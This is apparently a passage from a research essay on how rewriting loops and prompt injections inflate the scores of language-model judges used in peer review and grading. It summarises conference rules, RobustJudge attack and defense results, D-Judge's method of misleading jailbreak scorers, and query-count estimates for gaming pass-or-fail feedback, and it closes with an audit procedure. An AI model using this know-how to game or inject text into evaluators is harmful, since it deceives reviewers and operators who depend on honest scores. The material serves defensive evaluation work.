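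Text optimized for a model judge seems to impress people less than it impresses the judge. Human readers rated the GPT-3.5 essays less favorably than the judge did, and experts barely raised their ratings for answers written with preambles. The human rater in the translation study by Xu, Zhu and colleagues found no measurable improvement. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, which involved no rewriting loop, people barely responded to a feature that several judges rewarded.

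These studies are small, and none covers scientific papers. Still, they suggest that optimization finds the weaknesses of whoever does the scoring. A loop run against a model finds changes that raise that model's score, and these will work only on people who judge those changes the same way the model does. Training on human ratings selects directly for output that exploits human weaknesses, so Wen's result doesn't mean that a loop's output will fool people equally well.

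When people and judges are fooled by the same rhetoric, blind ratings can make an exploit look like persuasion. Hatzel and colleagues note that whether their loop's gains count as gaming depends on how far we trust human reviewers to look beyond surface improvements. This affects measurement more than the definition, which refers to careful and competent evaluators rather than typical ones.

Researchers could get closer to that standard by giving readers the source material, a list of the edits and enough time after the blind rating, then asking whether they stand by the higher score. An admissions officer would probably withdraw credit for an invented friend, but the adjudicator in the deposit case would still give credit for the signed move-in report. A reviewer who learned that "complementary data regimes" meant the same two datasets as before might withdraw the praise, unless the datasets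 do complement each other.

This second step can't settle every case, because some scores measure taste. If a score is meant to measure vividness, and informed, careful readers still prefer the more vivid version of an essay, the judge hasn't made a mistake by preferring it too. But a wrong mathematics answer remains wrong however many people accept it. Papers involve both kinds of judgment. Whether the evidence supports a claim doesn't depend on taste, but how interesting the claim is partly does. Human tests of rewritten papers should therefore collect separate ratings for soundness, clarity and importance, since the same rewrite could deserve a higher score on one but not another.

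## What the operator of a judge can test and change

The operator of a judge decides who may query it, what it returns and how much its verdict counts. The operator can also run a rewriting loop against the judge before anyone else does, but can't see how often an author has rewritten a text privately.

### Who can query the judge

A loop works best with feedback from the judge that will give the real verdict. AAAI's trial of AI reviews ruled this out because authors could not run a paper through the system before submitting it (*FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program*, 2025). According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review, labeled as such, with comments but no score or recommendation, and people made all the decisions. In a survey reported in the same study, only 13.8%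 of the responding reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Authors could still practice on a substitute system. AAAI disclosed that the system used an OpenAI reasoning model and listed its stages, and Biswas and colleagues later published details of the prompts. These disclosures let outsiders check the system, but they would also help an author build a close copy if the conference used it again. Some survey respondents worried that authors would optimize papers for the AI's preferences instead of scientific quality.

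A public feedback tool gives authors some practice without access to the real judge. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *ICML Experimental Program using Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, announced one for ICML 2026 that gave authors written feedback before the deadline and never showed it to reviewers. Each eligible author had one voucher for one paper, but the announcement set no limit per paper, so coauthors could perhaps have pooled their vouchers to run the same paper several times. For NeurIPS 2026, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, allowed only one run per paper. They also kept the tool out of every part of the review process, so tuning a paper to it would help only if the changes also appealed to the actual reviewers.

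One run is too few for a loop, but it allows one revision based on one review, which was enough to raise scores in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues. Feedback can also lead to real improvements. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues surveyed authors after an AI paper assistant had processed about 4,500 papers (*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*). Of the respondents with experimental results, 31% had run new experiments because of the feedback. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, but an operator who bans all practice feedback would lose some of these improvements.

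Some judges have no operator. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the 2026 conference rejected 497 papers because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models. If a reviewer secretly asks a chatbot for a verdict, the conference can't stop authors from querying the same chatbot as often as they like.

### Rules on AI editing and hidden instructions

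Conferences forbid hidden instructions to a model but mostly allow AI editing. ICML lets authors use language models for writing and research as long as they take responsibility for the content. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a section on AI use. Authors must report help with tasks such as writing proofs or interpreting results, but the policy only recommends reporting help with drafting or readability, so an author who used a loop to polish the wording might not have to disclose it. But the policy treats a substantial falsehood produced by a model, such as an invented result, as the authors' own ethics violation.

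ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* defines prompt injection as inserting "specially crafted text into the paper, with the intention to manipulate LLMs". ICML can reject all of an author's submissions as a penalty, even if some coauthors didn't know about the injection. Read literally, the definition might cover a paragraph that a loop had tuned to an AI reviewer, even though it contains no instructions. But the organizers would have to establish intent, and the text could look like ordinary editing. ICLR's narrower rule treats a hidden prompt injection as collusion if it leads to a positive review written by a model.

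The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the NeurIPS 2026 organizers hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who upload the papers to chatbots. An operator who scans for injections has to ignore the ones the organizers added.

### Testing a judge with RobustJudge

Li and colleagues built the RobustJudge test suite for *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. It runs 15 attacks and 8 defenses on tasks such as translation, summarization and programming. Each attack changes a deliberately poor answer. Eight attacks make a fixed change, usually by inserting prepared text that addresses the judge or imitates its output. The other seven, including PAIR and TAP, search for a change that works.

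An attack may also improve the answer, so RobustJudge subtracts any change in quality from the change in the judge's score:

corrected gain = 0.1 × (s′ − s) − (q′ − q)

Here s and s′ are the judge's scores out of ten before and after the attack, and q and q′ are quality scores from 0 to 1. If the judge's score rises from 4 to 7 and quality rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the corrected gain is 0.1 × 3 − 0.10 = 0.20, or two points out of ten. The study reports the average corrected gain over all answers.

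The quality score for translations and summaries comes from an automatic comparison with a reference answer, but an operator would need human ratings for essays and scientific papers. The study also counts an attack as successful whenever the corrected gain is above zero, so an insertion that lowers the quality score by 0.05 and leaves the judge's score unchanged counts as a success.

On translations, a combination of several fixed insertions was the most effective attack against all four judges. It succeeded on 94.6% of answers, and in pairwise tests the judges preferred the poor answer 51.1% of the time. The search methods did worse, and some had a negative average corrected gain. But their budgets were fixed, and a longer search might have done better. These results suggest testing for inserted text first, since an attacker can use it without making any queries. They don't show that a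 fixed rewording beats a rewriting loop, because the winning insertions were prompt injections.

Li and colleagues also tested a commercial judge run by Alibaba Cloud. Ready-made attacks barely moved the score of one flawed answer, and a search guided by the judge's scores didn't reliably raise it. Combining the search with irrelevant changes moved the score a lot, sometimes lowering it. A test on one answer doesn't show how common the problem is, but operators can easily check whether irrelevant changes affect their own judge's scores.

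The grading prompt greatly affected how often the attack worked. Against one fixed insertion, the small model Mistral-7B preferred the poor translation in 37.5% of comparisons with a basic prompt and in 96.3% with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The researchers then tuned a prompt by replacing one component at a time and keeping whichever version resisted the attack best, which cut Mistral's rate to 14.2%. But OpenChat, the model they used for the tuning, chose the poor answer in 6.1% of comparisons with the tuned prompt and 2.1% with Arena-Hard's. This contradicts their conclusion that the tuned prompt consistently outperforms the existing ones. An operator therefore has to test each combination of model and prompt.

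A newer or larger model isn't a safe choice either. Seven attacks had an average success rate of 82.8% against GPT-5, compared with 62.3% against JudgeLM-13B, a much smaller model trained for judging. But they raised GPT-5's scores less, with an average corrected gain of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for JudgeLM. Which model is more robust depends on whether small score changes matter to the operator.

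### What the defenses cost

The table shows five of the defenses on translation tasks. The figure for no defense follows from the reductions that the study reports.

| Defense | Attacks that still succeed | Benign utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Re-tokenization (splitting the text into unusual fragments) | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Filter for unpredictable wording, whole text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
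| Filter for unpredictable wording, by passage | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language-model detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Markers around the submitted text | 61.1% | 93.4% |

Re-tokenization stopped the most attacks but badly disrupted ordinary judging. The language-model detector, which takes one extra model call per answer, kept more than twice as much benign utility. These percentages measure different things, though, because benign utility for a detector or filter is the share of honest answers it lets through, while for re-tokenization and markers it is how well they preserve the judge's normal scores.

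Li and colleagues average the attack success rate and the loss of benign utility. The detector has the lowest, and therefore best, average of the eight defenses, at 30.3%. But the average with no defense is 29.9%, so by this measure all eight defenses are worse than none.

Equal weights make sense only if attacks and honest submissions matter equally. If 50 of 1,000 submissions contained an attack, then at the rates in the table the detector would cut successful attacks from about 30 to 14, but it would also block about 317 honest submissions. An operator could send flagged texts to a person instead of rejecting them, but that person would have to check several hundred harmless ones. The rates varied widely between languages, so another operator's numbers could be very different.

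The study didn't test attackers who knew which defense was in place. Its filters also check for signs of tampering, and a well-written paragraph from a rewriting loop may have none.

### Misleading the attacker's scorer

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) protects a chatbot by interfering with the feedback in a jailbreak loop. It rewrites each of the chatbot's answers before the attacker's judge scores it. The new wording keeps the meaning but looks more harmful to a model, so the judge scores the attack too highly. The loop then stops on a harmless answer or bases its next prompts on an attempt that only seemed promising.

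To train the rewriter, the researchers collected pairs of answers that had the same meaning but that a safety classifier rated differently. After each rewrite, a second model checks whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

Five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o succeeded on an average of 58.3% of harmful requests without a defense and 8.6% with D-Judge. The best conventional defense tested, a model that screens the conversation for unsafe content, reduced the average only to 40.4%. Gong and colleagues measured success on the chatbot's original answer at the point where the attack ended, so the rewriting could not distort their evaluation. D-Judge also reduced PAIR's success rate from 64.0% to 30.0% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36.0%.

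Some of D-Judge's protection depends on the attacker stopping too soon. The most resistant attack, X-Teaming, succeeded 73.0% of the time without a defense and 17.0% with D-Judge. When the researchers let it continue after its judge had given the maximum score, the rate rose to 30.8%. Telling the attacker's judge that the answers might be rewritten made little difference. A version of D-Judge trained to make answers look less harmful also reduced the attack's success rate, to 34.8%, which suggests that misleading feedback in either direction disrupts the search. D-Judge is unlikely to help against prompts that an attacker has already optimized on another model.

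The method doesn't carry over directly to someone who runs a judge. In a jailbreak loop, the misleading score comes from the attacker's own judge, and honest users of the chatbot never need that score. In essay grading or peer review, the score is what the operator provides. If the dispute service in the deposit case gave the tenant a distorted score to confuse a rewriting loop, it would also mislead tenants who had never used a loop. The service could distort practice scores and keep the final ones accurate, but honest users rely on practice scores too.

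The study's results on two scoring scales may still be useful to such an operator. With GPT-4o as the judge, a rewrite with the same meaning raised the score for 54.1% of answers on a four-point scale and 70.2% on a ten-point scale. A coarser scale hides small shifts, which probably explains part of the difference, but the four-point prompt also asked for a reason and a confidence level.

### Measures that still need a direct test

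Researchers have tested a few defenses against optimized text. Paraphrasing a tuned abstract removed part of its gain, rewriting answers in a plain style removed most of the gain from BITE, and commit-first judging kept wrong mathematics answers from passing. Nobody seems to have run a loop against a judge protected by query limits, coarse or delayed scores, random changes of judge, or human checks of large score changes. Conferences already use some of these measures, but the case for using them against loops is indirect.

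**Query limits** make long searches harder. They do less against the first rewrite, which often brings a large share of the gain. Authors can also search against a substitute judge and keep part of the gain, and an author with a single query could use it to check the final version. Limits have to apply to the text as well as the account, as the change from ICML's vouchers to NeurIPS's shows.

**Coarse scores**, such as pass or fail, give a loop less information, but if the judge is noisy, the loop can recover some of it by scoring the same text repeatedly. Suppose the pass mark is 5.5 and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If an edit raises a text's true score from 5.4 to 5.7, its chance of passing rises from 45% to 60%. An author who sees only pass or fail needs about 170 queries per version for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level,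 compared with about 110 when exact scores are visible. If the true score instead rises from 4.0 to 4.3, far below the pass mark, the author needs about 540 pass-or-fail queries per version. Hiding scores therefore protects least near the pass mark, where a small gain is most likely to change the result.

Removing the score, as AAAI did, won't stop a loop that can read comments, because an evaluator model like the one in the repackaging study can turn the comments into ratings.

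**Delays** limit the number of rounds before a deadline. The NeurIPS tool was available for seven days and was meant to return each answer within 12 hours. At 12 hours per answer, an author with unlimited runs could have completed 14 rounds, more than the eight in the repackaging study. The limit of one run therefore restricted authors much more than the delay did.

**Random variation of the judge or prompt** would prevent an author from tuning a text to one known judge. The transfer results suggest it would remove only some of the gain, and an author could respond by optimizing against several judges at once. Scores could also depend unfairly on which judge is drawn. In the repackaging study, GPT-5-mini rated the original papers more than a point higher on average than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Having every judge score every text would be fairer but costs more. RobustJudge's results are another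 reason for caution, because a random choice among prompts will sometimes pick a weak one. In a 2026 trial, NeurIPS is letting some reviewers question a model themselves, so authors have no single grading prompt to copy.

Judging several submissions together might also help. Li and colleagues had one small model choose the best of two to ten answers, and the manipulated answer won less often as the number of answers grew, with the sharpest drop between two and three. But a judge that chose at random would also pick the manipulated answer less often, 33% of the time with three answers instead of 50% with two, so the drop doesn't prove that the judge became harder to fool.

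**Human review of large score changes** requires two versions of the text, but an author who runs a loop in private submits only the last one. The operator has both versions when an author revises a paper during review. ICLR automatically compares such revisions with the original submission, and reviewers may ignore changes that depart too far from it. An operator could also score both versions and have a person review any large rise. With one score per version and the same noise of 0.8 points, about 19% of unedited papers would appear to rise by at least a point, or about 4,300 false alarms at AAAI's scale. Averaging four scores per version would cut the number to about 900.

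### An audit procedure

An operator can measure how much a rewriting loop raises a particular judge's scores before relying on those scores. The numbers below suit a judge that rates texts from 1 to 10, and the operator can scale them up or down.

1. **Set the budget and the rules.** Draw 50 texts at random, because choosing low-scoring ones would inflate the gains. Decide which parts the attacker model may change. Eight rounds with one candidate and three scores each take 24 queries per text.
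2. **Measure the baseline.** Score each original eight times, in a new conversation each time. Later, score it eight more times without any edits to see how much the scores drift.
3. **Run the loop and two controls.** In the first control, the attacker model writes eight versions without feedback, and the operator keeps the one with the highest average over three scores. In the second, the model rewrites the text once. The first control shows how much of the gain comes from making several attempts, and the second shows how much comes from ordinary editing.
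4. **Draw fresh scores.** Score the three final versions of each text eight times and ignore the scores that guided the selection. The total so far is 88 queries per text, or 4,400 for the whole audit. Biswas and colleagues put the cost of AAAI's system at less than a dollar per paper, so at that price the audit would cost less than $4,400. If the true gains vary between texts with a standard deviation of one point, the average gain will have a margin of error of about 0.3 points.
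5. **Plant known faults.** Biswas's team inserted 783 errors into published papers, and AAAI's system identified 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. An operator could run a loop on such papers, with the faulty passages locked so that the loop can't correct them. If the judge then reports fewer of the faults, the rewriting has hidden real problems. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.
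6. **Ask people about a sample.** For 30 texts, have five readers rate the original and five others rate the loop's version, without telling them which it is. That makes 150 ratings per version, slightly more than the 140 or so needed to detect a half-point rise. Give the readers the source material and ask about soundness and clarity separately. Afterwards, show them the edits and ask whether they stand by their ratings.
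7. **Compare the gains.** Subtract the rise in the readers' ratings from the rise in the judge's scores for the same texts, with both on the same scale. Also count how many decisions changed.
8. **Repeat the test.** Run the loop again with each proposed defense switched on, and tell the attacker model how the defense works. A new model or grading prompt needs its own audit.
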